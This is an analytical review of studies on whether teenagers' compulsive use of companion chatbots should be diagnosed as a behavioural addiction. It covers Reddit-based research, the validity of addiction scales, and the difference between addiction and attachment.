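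The reasons teenagers gave for starting to use chatbots suggest how much the choice of sample matters. Emotional reasons (coping, loneliness and mental health) were coded 76 times, and creativity and entertainment 18 times. In Pew's national survey, the proportions were almost exactly reversed. Distressed teenagers may be more likely to get into trouble with chatbots, or they may just be more likely to write about it on Reddit. The sample can't separate these explanations, and at least 224 of the 318 posts gave no codable reason.

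The posts are much better evidence for a narrower claim, that some teenagers lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it. Dozens of people describe this, unprompted and from separate accounts, 92% of which contributed a single post. Some may exaggerate, but it is hard to believe that all of them do. They wrote during the trouble or soon after, so they had less to misremember than someone filling in a questionnaire a year later. They also mention things a good questionnaire should ask about, such as reinstalling the app, which someone adapting a gambling scale would be unlikely to think of.

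### Larger and broader samples

Two of the same researchers later worked on a much larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). It started with 260 subreddits and ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model judged likely to be by teenagers. The sample is still selective, because the researchers' instructions for picking quotations gave priority to dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. The largest of the seven themes, with 1,730 posts, covers the harms of reliance, but it combines loss of control with guilt, stigma, screen time and trouble at school, so its size is a poor measure of how many of the writers had impaired control.

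The follow-up is more useful for showing what the six components leave out. The researchers grouped the quotations by topic rather than by a preset list, and 1,553 posts concerned the comfort of having someone always available. One person tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations, then found the courage to tell a crush. Other accounts are troubling. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another noticed their own personality becoming more like the character they played. A further 801 posts concerned bots that began behaving in romantic, sexual or stereotyped ways, often against the user's wishes. These are serious matters for a parent or a designer, but an addiction diagnosis would not describe any of them.

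Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, avoided some selection bias by leaving out the subreddits of particular apps, whose members are already invested in those apps. They took 1,489 posts from two general subreddits for teenagers. A post qualified if it named a companion product or described someone using a chatbot for company, support or role-play, so casual users and sceptics could appear as well. Attachment or dependence came up as a risk in 19% of the posts, and emotional support as a benefit in 27%. These are shares of posts, not of teenagers, but they are a better guide to how common each theme is than a sample chosen for its talk of addiction. *Technically Love* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts about human-AI romance by users of all ages, found a similar contrast, with 85 posts in the topic covering addiction, overreliance and harm to mental health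 and 200 in the topic on positive intimate relationships.

Berkane and colleagues began with separate categories for attachment and compulsive use, but merged them because they found the two hard to separate in practice. Their 19% therefore includes both a teenager who had confided in a bot when lonely and now regretted the attachment, and one who described a session of about forty hours without sleep or food. It would also include both Ana and Beth. That is reasonable in a study of what parents notice, but a diagnosis has to distinguish between such cases, and the researchers' difficulty suggests that posts alone may not be enough to do so.

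The same study also has a little evidence from subreddits for parents. Of 139 posts there, 22 (16%) mentioned attachment or dependence, a rate close to the teenagers' own. Some parents described catching a child on Character.AI when the child was supposed to be asleep. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the late nights teenagers describe are real.

### Ten roles and six changed meanings

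In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether signs of addiction also depend on the chatbot's role. They gathered 248,830 posts from seven subreddits about AI companions, again from users of all ages, and had a language model extract 8,207 interactions in which a person expressed a need and the chatbot responded. The model labelled the chatbot's role in each interaction, and the researchers grouped these labels into ten roles: friend (36% of interactions), romantic partner (31%), coach (13%), guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker. The model then marked each interaction for signs of addiction.

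The signs differed by the chatbot's role. Mood modification was the most common overall and reached 38% for romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was most associated with coaches, at 25%, compared with 19% for guardians and 17% for friends. The paper calls it notable that such practical roles carry this risk. Another possible explanation is that people who ask a chatbot for coaching often already have trouble with work or relationships, and a model can't determine from one short exchange whether the trouble or the chatbot use came first.

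A bigger difficulty is that the six signs differ somewhat from Griffiths's. The researchers renamed most of them and gave the model one example post for each, and in several cases the new label or the example changes the sign's meaning. All six examples closely match posts quoted in the earlier study of teenagers, so the two studies are not independent.

| Griffiths's component | New label | Example given to the model | How well it fits |
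|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Temperament modification | Thinks all day about a character they consider their girlfriend | Well |
| Mood modification | Mood modification | Has bots offer comfort and say that they believe in the user | Well, but so does much ordinary use |
| Tolerance | Attachment to chatbot | Grew attached to a bot and talked to him every day | Poorly: no sign that the effect has faded |
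| Withdrawal | Anxiety after quitting | Is anxious whenever offline and misses the bot | Partly: the user has not quit |
| Conflict | Life disruption | Wants to quit but feels unable to | Poorly: describes impaired control |
| Relapse | Inability to quit | Keeps reinstalling the app after trying to stop | Well |

The written definition of tolerance still includes needing more interaction for the same effect. But a model given the label "attachment" and an example about attachment will probably mark affectionate posts. The count for this sign then partly measures how many people are fond of their chatbots, and the finding that romantic partners often come with "strong attachment" is close to true by definition.

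One example in the paper shows how loosely the criteria can be applied. A user sent a chatbot boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing, squirming and "completely distracted at work". The researchers count this as both mood modification and salience because, they say, the chatbot dominates the person's temperament and routines. But being distracted for an afternoon by one flirtatious message is not enough to show that, and most people who have started a new relationship would meet the same standard.

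Agarwal and colleagues checked the model against human annotators on a sample of 40 interactions, and its accuracy for the addiction signs was 0.80. But the annotators used the researchers' definitions of the signs, so their agreement with the model is evidence of reliability, not validity.

### Stories, companions and endless questions

People who call themselves addicted may not all have the same problem. Shen and colleagues looked for different types of problem in 334 entries from 14 subreddits, written by users of all ages, and could assign 224 to one of three types. Their coding is more reliable than the coding in the study of teenagers. Three people coded the same trial samples, tightened the rules where they disagreed, and reached a kappa of 0.78 before dividing up the rest.

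The most common type, called Escapist Roleplay, has 125 entries. The user becomes absorbed in invented worlds and comes to prefer them to ordinary life. One such person spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters instead of doing schoolwork. In the 86 Pseudosocial Companion entries, the user is attached to a chatbot as they would be to a friend or partner. The remaining 13 entries are Epistemic Rabbit Holes, in which someone compulsively asks question after question, often with no character involved. One person in this group decided to stop after noticing headaches and brain fog.

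According to the study, all three types share the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. They can type a request for practically any topic or character, shape the replies in detail, and start as many chats as they like. A gambler runs out of money and a novel ends, but a role-player with another idea for a story can start it at once. This is a persuasive account of why chatbots appeal to people, but it explains addiction less well, because every user has the same easy access and many can presumably stop. The study includes none of those users, so it can't show why some people can stop and others can't.

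Teenagers' circumstances may contribute to their compulsive use. Among the companion entries that mentioned any background factor, 57% described loneliness. Among the role-play entries that mentioned one, about half described maladaptive daydreaming, fantasizing so absorbing that it interferes with daily life. One writer had struggled with this for a long time before Character.AI made it far more intense. Such a case would be weaker evidence of a new addiction by Brand and colleagues' tests because the daydreaming came first, though the problem is no less serious for the person.

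The symptoms also help test whether attachment is the better explanation. Among entries that reported symptoms, trouble managing emotions was about twice as common in companion cases as in role-play cases (36% against 17%), but relapse was about equally common (22% and 23%). If love or loneliness fully explained compulsive use, we would expect people attached to a particular chatbot to relapse more than people absorbed in stories. The numbers are small (13 and 19 entries) and the types overlap, but this is some of the better evidence here that impaired control can occur without a strong bond to one character.

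Tolerance again fits poorly. Shen and colleagues did not find it in the usual sense of needing more and more time. They suggest that it may instead appear as wider use, with more chats open at once, more kinds of task and more kinds of support. Similarly, in research on gaming, players rarely describe needing more hours and instead talk about wanting new rewards or story outcomes. But people also use an app more widely when they discover that it is good for several things, and that is not tolerance. The absence of tolerance in the usual sense could mean that the criterion needs redefining, or that the condition is not the one the criteria describe. Shen and colleagues pursue only the first possibility.

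In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, first author Karen Shen says the work is the first "to make a strong case for AI addiction". The posts are strong evidence that some people's chatbot use harms them and that they can't easily stop, which answers critics who had seen too little evidence of harm. But everyone in the sample already calls this addiction, so the study can't settle whether they are right to. Senior author Dongwook Yoon adds that the problem is growing, which may well be true, but one collection of posts with no comparison over time doesn't show it.

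### How people stop

Teenagers' accounts of quitting offer clues to what kept the habit going. In the sample of teenagers, 40 posts described a growing realization that the app was doing harm, and 36 asked other users how to quit. In another 18, teenagers reported using it less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. One who had found a boyfriend "figured there was no reason to roleplay with a bot anymore". Others said that the urge faded when they spent more time with friends. The researchers' design proposals, called CARE, accordingly include making it easier to leave the app.

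Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which people rated a way of cutting down. The most common way was to break the habit, usually by deleting the app or the account, which 13 people found helpful and 15 did not. Replacing the chatbot with something similar seems to have worked better for role-players. Taking up other outlets or hobbies, such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with people, was rated helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Seeking out real relationships helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players who did.

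Seven people is a very small sample. If the type of use made no difference, four successes and three failures would still match it this closely by chance about once in 35 times, and the researchers compared several strategies before picking out this one. People who have recovered also tend to credit whatever they were doing at the time. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the chatbot had been replacing something, a friend in one case and a story in the other.

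Losing interest in a chatbot when friends are around doesn't rule out addiction, since people also give up drinking or gambling when they marry or find work. But a teenager whose urge to chat disappears when a friend calls has probably not lost much control. Teenagers who have friends and still reinstall the app are harder to classify, and the posts don't show how many of them there are.

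## Telling strong involvement from disorder

Anyone who says that a teenager is addicted to a chatbot, in the sense in which some people are addicted to gambling, is making four claims:

1. The teenager shows the signs on the lists for gambling and gaming.
2. Those signs mean the same thing in a chatbot user as in a gambler.
3. The chatting causes significant harm, and the harm lasts.
4. No other condition explains the behaviour better.

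If one of these claims is false, the teenager may still need help, but addiction would be the wrong name for the problem. Critics have mostly attacked the claim about what the signs mean, where their evidence is strongest.

Two invented sixteen-year-olds illustrate the difficulty. Carla writes role-play with a chatbot for about four hours a day. She plans plots on the bus to school, would happily write for longer, and gets restless on camping trips without a signal. After a bad day she sometimes writes to take her mind off it. But she sleeps well, gets good marks, has two close friends who read her stories, and has never wanted to cut down.

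Dan chats for about an hour a night, starting at one in the morning. Afterwards he is too awake to sleep, so he dozes through lessons, and he has failed two subjects since September. He has deleted the app six times and reinstalled it within days. He hardly thinks about it during the day.

Carla is highly involved, while Dan's use is compulsive. Counting hours would wrongly identify Carla as the one with a disorder. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, a paper on how to define behavioural addictions, repeats a common warning that the amount of use is not enough to establish an addiction. A list of symptoms can also lead to the wrong person being identified.

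### Teenagers who call themselves addicted

The Reddit posts are the main evidence that some teenagers show the signs. Loscalzo and Giannini (2025), in *Methodological issues in behavioral addictions’ research*, object to relying on self-diagnosis, because a patient who reports panic attacks or depression may have something else, and a clinician has to find out. They criticize researchers who proposed "problematic Tinder use" as a subject for study and supported it with two anecdotes about girls who called the app addictive. They also cite a study of people who played Star Wars games, called themselves addicted and said that the hobby impaired their lives, but scored below the questionnaire's cut-off for addiction.

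The Star Wars example could support the opposite conclusion. If people say a hobby is damaging their lives and a questionnaire doesn't detect it, the questionnaire may be at fault. The objection is also weaker when teenagers describe what they did instead of diagnosing themselves as addicted. A fifteen-year-old is well placed to report, for example, "I deleted it and reinstalled it the same week."

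Loscalzo and Giannini recommend that researchers who suspect a new addiction assess the whole person without a hypothesis, rather than interview people to confirm one. This would give better evidence than forum posts, but the posts are enough to show that some teenagers have impaired control. They are much weaker evidence for tolerance and withdrawal, so the claim that teenagers show those two signs is doubtful.

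### A recipe for new addictions

Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, warned that the confirmatory approach could lead researchers to class almost any activity as an addiction. Overpathologizing means classing ordinary or merely intense behaviour as a disorder. Loscalzo and Giannini summarise the approach in three steps. Researchers hear of people who do something to excess and assume these people are addicted. They write a questionnaire by adapting the symptoms of drug addiction. Then they look for, and find, the risk factors that usually accompany drug addiction.

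Research on tango dancers shows how researchers can come to propose a new addiction. In *Argentine tango*, Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013) observed one dancer who seemed to meet the criteria for dependence. They then surveyed other dancers online, using criteria that included those of DSM-IV, the previous edition of the American manual. Other researchers have proposed addictions to tanning, fortune-telling and milk tea. Loscalzo and Giannini list a recent study of chatbot dependence alongside these.

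The last step is the easiest to mistake for independent evidence. If a questionnaire asks whether people use chatbots to escape bad feelings, people with depression will tend to score higher because they have more bad feelings to escape. A researcher may then report that depression is a risk factor for chatbot addiction, as it is for alcoholism, and take this as a sign that the two conditions are alike, even though the similarity came from the question.

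The symptoms can also change meaning when researchers adapt them. Loscalzo and Giannini note that one proposal for internet addiction counted a need for better computer equipment as tolerance. Another, for mobile phone addiction, counted a need for newer models, a standard by which most people who have ever replaced a phone would show some tolerance.

Research on chatbot use often borrows criteria for drug disorders. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) reports that by early 2025 there were at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on those criteria. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a later review of research on problematic AI use, found that many studies explicitly adopt the addiction framework. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences,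 impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and they found no such evidence for chatbots.

They also compare the worry about chatbots with earlier moral panics about new technologies. This argument is weaker than their point about missing evidence, because a mistaken panic about one technology is little evidence about the dangers of the next. The point about missing evidence is a little weaker now that studies of Reddit posts have supplied many accounts of impaired control and harm, though none of them amounts to a clinical assessment.

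Researchers can reasonably start by borrowing a familiar list of criteria, and some of the gambling criteria were borrowed too. But a high score on a borrowed list doesn't prove that the list was appropriate.

### Core and peripheral signs

One way to check whether the borrowed signs mean the same thing is to see which of them occur together and which are associated with being unwell. In 2007, John Charlton and Ian Danforth examined which signs occur together in online gaming. According to *Deconstructing the components model of addiction* (Fournier, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2023), Charlton and Danforth used questions based on an earlier version of the six components and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions by how closely people's answers to them vary together.

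The questions fell into two groups, which Charlton and Danforth called "addiction" (relapse, withdrawal and conflict) and "engagement" (salience, tolerance and euphoria, meaning a buzz of excitement while playing). Researchers now often call the first group core signs and the second peripheral signs. On this view, a player who thinks about a game all day and wants to play more may just love the game, but one who keeps failing to stop probably has a problem.

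The closest large body of evidence on teenagers is about social media. Fournier and colleagues tested the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has one question for each of Griffiths's six components. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* tested the same scale and the Social Media Disorder Scale, whose nine questions come from the DSM-5 gaming criteria. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) tested the Social Media Disorder Scale on data from a 2017 international survey of school pupils. All three studies found that salience and tolerance separated from the other signs.

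| Study | Who took part | Salience and tolerance | The other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fournier and colleagues | 4,256 Italians aged 13 to 78 | No link to any symptoms measured | Linked to twelve measures of symptoms |
| *Salience and tolerance are not indicators* | 2,761 students in Spain, average age 14.8 | Less depression, anxiety and loneliness | More depression, anxiety and loneliness |
| *Addictive use of social media scales* | 190,335 pupils in 40 countries, average age 13.6 | Negligible links or none | Weak links to psychological and sleep problems |

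The Spanish analysis considered both groups of signs at once, so in effect it compared teenagers who had similar scores on the core signs. Among these, the ones who thought more about social media and wanted more of it were somewhat better off. This doesn't mean that teenagers who think about social media all day are generally happier than others. But it is still a problem for a scale that adds a point each for thinking about social media and wanting more of it, because the extra points would make the better-off teenagers look more addicted.

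Researchers disagree about this division. In a 2023 commentary, Amendola concluded that the Bergen questions measure only one thing. Fournier, Schimmenti and Musetti replied in *Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction* that the commentary had covered only some of the relevant statistical models, and that the division held across several datasets. Amendola then ran another analysis in *A reply to “Further evidence for the bidimensionality of the components model of addiction”* and again found a single dimension.

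They could probably keep disagreeing because both descriptions fit the data well. In the international survey, treating all the signs as one group scored 0.978 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, and separating them scored 0.981. With a sample that large, even a tiny improvement is statistically clear. The dispute also matters less than it may seem, because even if all six signs tend to rise together, it may matter a great deal which of them a particular teenager has. Similarly, height and weight go together closely enough to be summarized as "size", but a doctor needs both to tell whether a patient is overweight.

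Other reservations are more serious. Both scales measure salience and tolerance with only one question each, which is weak evidence for conclusions about either. The psychologist Joël Billieux also co-wrote all three studies in the table and both critiques described above, so the five papers are not independent of one another. Loscalzo and Giannini do cite a study of Instagram use by another team, led by Marengo, that found the same division.

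The studies also mostly show which signs accompany unhappiness, and unhappiness is not the same as addiction. To measure mood modification, for example, Charlton and Danforth asked about excitement and found that it belonged with engagement. The Bergen scale instead has an item about using social media to forget personal problems, and answers to it belong with the core signs. A teenager who uses an app this way has problems to begin with, and Fournier and colleagues suggest that such use may be a poor way of coping, or a symptom of something else, rather than an addiction.

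The core signs are therefore better evidence of trouble than the peripheral ones, but they don't establish what the trouble is. Even the core signs had only weak links to problems in the international survey. Just 23% of the scale's statistical parameters were the same across the survey's regions, so the same score may mean different things in different countries.

Companion chatbots could produce a different pattern again. Thinking all day about one character who seems to love you may be more closely related to isolation than planning the next social media post is. Researchers would need to test this on people who use companion chatbots, including heavy users who are content. Until they do, the social media results are a good reason not to count preoccupation and growing use as symptoms of chatbot addiction, though those results don't prove these signs are always harmless.

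### Addicted to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in a satirical study, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took the questions from four published scales of problematic social media use and replaced references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends". Participants rated the resulting 37 statements, such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

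The researchers recruited through 11 British universities, and 807 adults completed the study, most of them women. They put the questionnaire through the usual tests for social media scales, and it passed most of them. Participants who took it again four weeks later gave similar answers. People with higher scores had spent more time with friends in the past week, took more risks with their health and were more willing to take ethical risks. Someone who believed in friend addiction could have cited all these results as evidence for it.

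Satchell and colleagues used two scoring rules from the Facebook research to decide who was an addict. The lenient rule required a rating of at least 3 on 19 of the 37 statements, and 69% of participants met it. The strict rule required at least 3 on every statement, and only five people (0.6%) met it.

The lenient rule classifies so many people as addicted partly because it counts a 3, which means "neither agree nor disagree". The average participant gave at least a 3 to about 22 statements, which is over the threshold. Another reason is that 20 of the 37 statements are about thinking of friends, longing to see them or seeing them out of boredom, so a person could qualify on these alone, without reporting any harm. Eleven others concern disruption, such as losing sleep or neglecting work to be with friends, and participants agreed with these much less (an average of 2.4, compared with 3.3).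 Even in a satirical questionnaire, the questions about harm seem better at leaving ordinary people out.

Griffiths has a fair answer to this study, because he requires all six components and most of the absurdity comes from a rule that requires only about half of the symptoms. When Satchell and colleagues required every symptom, almost no one counted as addicted to their friends. However, few people would rate 37 statements in a row at 3 or higher on any subject, so this result doesn't show that the strict rule identifies the right people.

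The study shows that the usual method would find an addiction whether or not there was one, which doesn't rule out that some people are addicted to social media or to chatbots. Time with friends is also limited because they get tired, go home and sometimes tell you that you are wrong, and we can't assume that the same limits apply to chatbots.

The field had an earlier satire. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" reportedly dates from 1995, when the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted mock diagnostic criteria to an online bulletin board. He later called it ridiculous to medicalize every behaviour.

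### How Carla and Dan would score

Suppose we adapt the six Bergen questions to chatbots and give them to Carla and Dan. They rate how often each item applied to them over the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

| Sign | What the question asks | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Spending a lot of time thinking about the chatbot or planning to use it | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | 5 | 2 |
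| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems | 3 | 2 |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when prohibited from using it | 3 | 2 |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down without success | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict | Using it so much that studies suffer | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 18 | 18 |

Carla and Dan have the same total score. The lenient rule for the original Facebook scale requires a 3 or more on at least four of the six questions, so Carla would count as addicted and Dan wouldn't. The strict rule requires a 3 or more on all six, so neither would qualify. Both rules exclude Dan, although he is the one who needs help.

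Removing salience and tolerance separates Carla from Dan much better. On the remaining four questions, which have a possible total of 4 to 20, Carla scores 8 and Dan scores 14. Most of Carla's 8 comes from mood modification and withdrawal, and her withdrawal score is doubtful because anger at a parent for taking her phone would also raise it.

*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* recommends questionnaires based on ICD-11, with direct questions about impaired control and functional impairment. Dan has both problems and Carla has neither, but Dan might not get a diagnosis even if WHO's gaming criteria applied to chatbots. His chatting takes priority over sleep, but a clinician could reasonably doubt whether one hour a night takes priority over his other interests. If the trouble began in September, it may also not have lasted long enough.

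The same study explains people like Carla with a theory that distinguishes two kinds of passion. In harmonious passion, people choose an activity freely and it fits in with the rest of their lives. In obsessive passion, they feel compelled to do it, and it crowds out other things. Someone with either kind might fill a notebook with plots, but the difference shows when something else needs attention. Carla can close the app for an exam or a friend's birthday.

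### Harm that lasts

Dan's failed subjects count as serious harm, and teenagers on Reddit describe similar losses. But someone can also lose a term's work during an ordinary unhappy episode, so diagnosing a lasting disorder requires evidence that the problem persists. That evidence is scarce even for behaviours that have been studied for longer. Vansteene and colleagues acknowledge that research on behavioural addictions lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to measure stability and impairment.

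*Natural course of behavioral addictions*, a five-year study, found that excessive involvement was often transient. The paper opens by describing addictions as chronic disorders, so its result casts doubt on classing these behaviours as addictions. If compulsive chatting usually fades within months, many teenagers would receive a diagnosis shortly before they recovered on their own.

A transient problem can still be an addiction, however. Many people who are dependent on tobacco or alcohol quit without treatment. Short problems are also more harmful in adolescence. A boy who fails a school year may feel the effects long after he has lost interest in the chatbot. It would be wrong to ignore him just because most people in his position recover.

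This is a reason to require a minimum duration for a diagnosis, as ICD-11 does, and to follow teenagers for at least a year before deciding how long the condition usually lasts. Help can start sooner. For example, Dan's parents can move his phone to the kitchen at night this week.

### Other conditions that could explain it

Even lasting harm might come from something other than addiction. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a definition of behavioural addiction in 2017 that requires significant impairment or distress and persistence over time, then excludes several kinds of case. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* lists the exclusions. A behaviour is not an addiction if:

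- an underlying disorder explains it
- the person wilfully chooses the activity, even though it impairs functioning
- it is intense and takes time from other parts of life, but causes no impairment or distress
- it is a way of coping, whether helpful or not

The exclusion for intense but harmless activity works well, and it would keep Carla from being diagnosed. The exclusion for wilful choice would cover a girl who neglects school because she has decided to become a novelist, since her parents' disagreement wouldn't make that decision a disorder. This second exclusion is harder to apply to someone who chooses the chatbot every night and regrets it the next day.

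The exclusion for coping is the most troublesome. Many teenagers turn to chatbots because they are sad or lonely, and this rule would exclude all of them, including those who later find they can't stop. Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, rejected the approach and argued for defining behavioural addictions by what they share with drug addictions. Alcohol shows why the exclusions are too broad. People often drink to cope with grief or anxiety, and many also have depression, but a doctor wouldn't refuse to diagnose alcohol dependence for either reason.

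Critics can answer that alcohol is a special case, because it changes the body in ways that can keep people drinking after the original reason has gone. Chatting has no such chemical effect. It might still become a habit that outlasts its cause, but researchers need to show this by checking whether the behaviour continues after the supposed cause goes away.

Dan may have insomnia or depression, and use the chatbot because he is awake anyway. If he also lies awake until three on nights without his phone, the chatbot probably isn't what keeps him awake. If treatment relieves his depression and he then leaves the app alone, depression was the better explanation. But if he is sleeping and feeling well again and still can't keep the app off his phone for a week, the chatting has become a separate problem.

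Clinicians don't always test the alternatives this seriously. Loscalzo and Giannini discuss a 45-year-old woman who told an addiction clinic that she was addicted to clairvoyance. Her clinicians considered obsessive-compulsive disorder and two anxiety diagnoses, then concluded that she had a fortune-telling addiction. Loscalzo and Giannini accept that this diagnosis may have been correct, but think the clinicians never treated the others as real possibilities. They also advise against introducing a new disorder when an existing diagnosis might explain the behaviour.

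A recent chatbot case has the same ambiguity. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a patient who first used a chatbot for comfort, which seemed to help, and later became seriously unwell, with pathological beliefs involving the chatbot. The patient was also stressed by work and caregiving, had withdrawn from other people and was sleeping badly. The paper says that causality cannot be established, yet it recommends behavioural addiction as a useful framework. Exhaustion and isolation could explain much of what happened without invoking addiction. The chatbot may still have made the illness worse, but that wouldn't necessarily make the patient's use of it an addiction.

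### The gaming precedent and the cost of waiting

Defenders of a chatbot diagnosis can point out that critics said much the same about gaming. *Video game addiction* (2017) called the proposed categories premature, objecting that researchers had taken their approach from drug abuse, that the construct was unstable, that clinical impairment might be low, and that a diagnosis would have effects outside the clinic. WHO still included gaming disorder in ICD-11 two years later.

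WHO's decision doesn't prove the critics wrong, since accepting the evidence doesn't make it any stronger. WHO also conceded a good deal to them by basing the diagnosis on impaired control and harm and making tolerance and withdrawal optional. The precedent therefore supports a narrow diagnosis for people like Dan much better than a long list of symptoms that Carla could meet.

Waiting for more evidence before defining a disorder avoids the harm of overpathologizing teenagers who are well, but it harms those who have a problem. If psychiatrists have no agreed description of the problem, researchers can't easily count cases or compare treatments, and the lack of evidence then becomes a reason to wait longer. A teenager who has tried for a year to stop may also be told that nothing is wrong with her.

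Still, a clinician can treat compulsive use without a new diagnosis. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, takes this position in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). He compares AI companies with drug cartels, says that chatbots sometimes cause harmful compulsive use, especially in the young and vulnerable, and opposes chatbot companionship for anyone under 18. But he considers it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals because there are so few systematic studies. For now, he wants clinicians to ask about chatbots whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms, and to draw on treatments for other behavioural addictions.

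Researchers could agree on provisional criteria for compulsive chatbot use, as the American Psychiatric Association did for gaming in 2013. To avoid the problems with that list, they should require both impaired control and functional impairment. They could record preoccupation and growing use without counting them towards a diagnosis, and check a year later whether either had predicted which teenagers were still struggling.

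## Attachment, grief and withdrawal

If a teenager's chatbot boyfriend disappeared overnight, she might cry for days. This could be withdrawal or heartbreak, but a questionnaire based on the criteria for gaming addiction would probably record it as withdrawal.

A gambler may have a favourite machine, but if the casino takes it away, he will usually move on to another. If Ana can't do the same with chatbot characters, her feelings are about one particular boyfriend, and attachment may explain them better than addiction does.

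### What makes a bond an attachment

Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular other and is distressed by separation. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain why infants cling to the people who look after them, and later psychologists extended it to adult couples. They usually look for four marks:

- seeking closeness: the person wants to be near the other
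- safe haven: the person turns to the other for comfort when frightened or upset
- secure base: knowing that the other is there makes the person readier to explore and take risks
- distress at separation: the person is upset when the other is out of reach

A chatbot can meet the first two features of attachment so easily that they don't tell us much. It is always available on a teenager's phone, and opening the app could be a search for closeness or just a habit. The secure base is more informative, because we wouldn't expect gambling to provide one, and gambling rarely leaves people better able to do without it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a user whose companion had helped them realize that they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out offline. The user then chose to end the relationship to live more fully among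 people.

Teenagers also describe distress at separation. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one teenager cried because a favourite bot was down, and another couldn't sleep before an update for fear that a chatbot lover would be gone by morning. Such distress is a mark of attachment but could equally be withdrawal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Some researchers prefer to call these bonds parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for audiences' one-sided bonds with media figures such as television presenters. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, point out that a bond with a companion chatbot is more personal and symmetrical, because the chatbot answers each user individually. Poonsiriwong and colleagues still class the bond as parasocial because the chatbot can't genuinely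 reciprocate. Both descriptions are reasonable, and a parasocial bond can also be an attachment, since none of the four marks of attachment requires the other party to feel anything.

The bond also has to be with a particular individual. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes a theory of how "an AI" becomes "this AI" for someone. Users come to know its voice or appearance, its usual manner, and their shared history with it. After an update, they use these features to judge whether it is still the same AI, and some features matter more than others. The theory is about robots, and Ru presents it as a set of conjectures to test. But it would explain why a change that engineers consider minor can feel like a death to a user if it alters the trait they cared about most.

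### Measuring attachment to an AI

The psychologists Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio published one of the first scales of attachment to AI in 2025. They first explored whether people use generative AI as, for example, a safe haven or a secure base. They then wrote a questionnaire measuring two dimensions from research on human relationships. Attachment anxiety is a need for reassurance from the AI and a fear that its responses will be inadequate. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with being close to it.

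Attachment dimensions such as anxiety describe how someone relates to an AI, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether they have a bond with it at all. In a marriage, low anxiety suggests that a person feels secure. Someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes could also score low, because they don't care enough about it to worry.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, studied emotional dependence on AI in 1,589 Chinese pupils with an average age of 14.6. They distinguish this dependence from addiction. The pupils' scores for it correlated only weakly with their scores for short-video addiction (0.22, where 1 is perfect), and a statistical model that treated the two as separate conditions fitted the answers far better than one that merged them.

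This is weaker evidence than it looks, because answers about AI will tend to group apart from answers about videos whatever the questions measure. A better comparison would be with compulsive use of AI, which the study didn't measure. The five questions also came from the "craving" part of a scale for dependence on other people, so researchers studying human relationships were already using the vocabulary of addiction before anyone adapted it to chatbots.

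The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* compared emotional dependence on AI with compulsive use across 37 studies. Both were associated with loneliness, so loneliness doesn't help tell them apart. Emotional dependence was also associated with anxious attachment and a tendency to see the AI as warm or human, while compulsive use was associated with depression, social anxiety, escapism and low self-esteem. These differences are some evidence that the two conditions are distinct.

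### Three reactions to losing a chatbot

Users' reactions to losing a chatbot are a better test of whether they are addicted or attached than a questionnaire. Withdrawal should ease with more of the same activity, such as talking to another chatbot, while grief is sorrow over a particular companion that nothing else can replace. Users may also just be angry that a company has made its product worse. The table lists the reactions we would expect in each case.

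| | Withdrawal | Grief | Anger at a worse product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user miss? | The activity | One character | Quality, features or choice |
| Would a different but equally good character help? | Mostly yes | Not much at first | Yes |
| Would getting the original back help? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it hurt if an update made the bot more capable but spoiled the relationship? | Not much | Yes | Not much |
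| Would the user feel it after choosing to quit? | Yes | Often | No |

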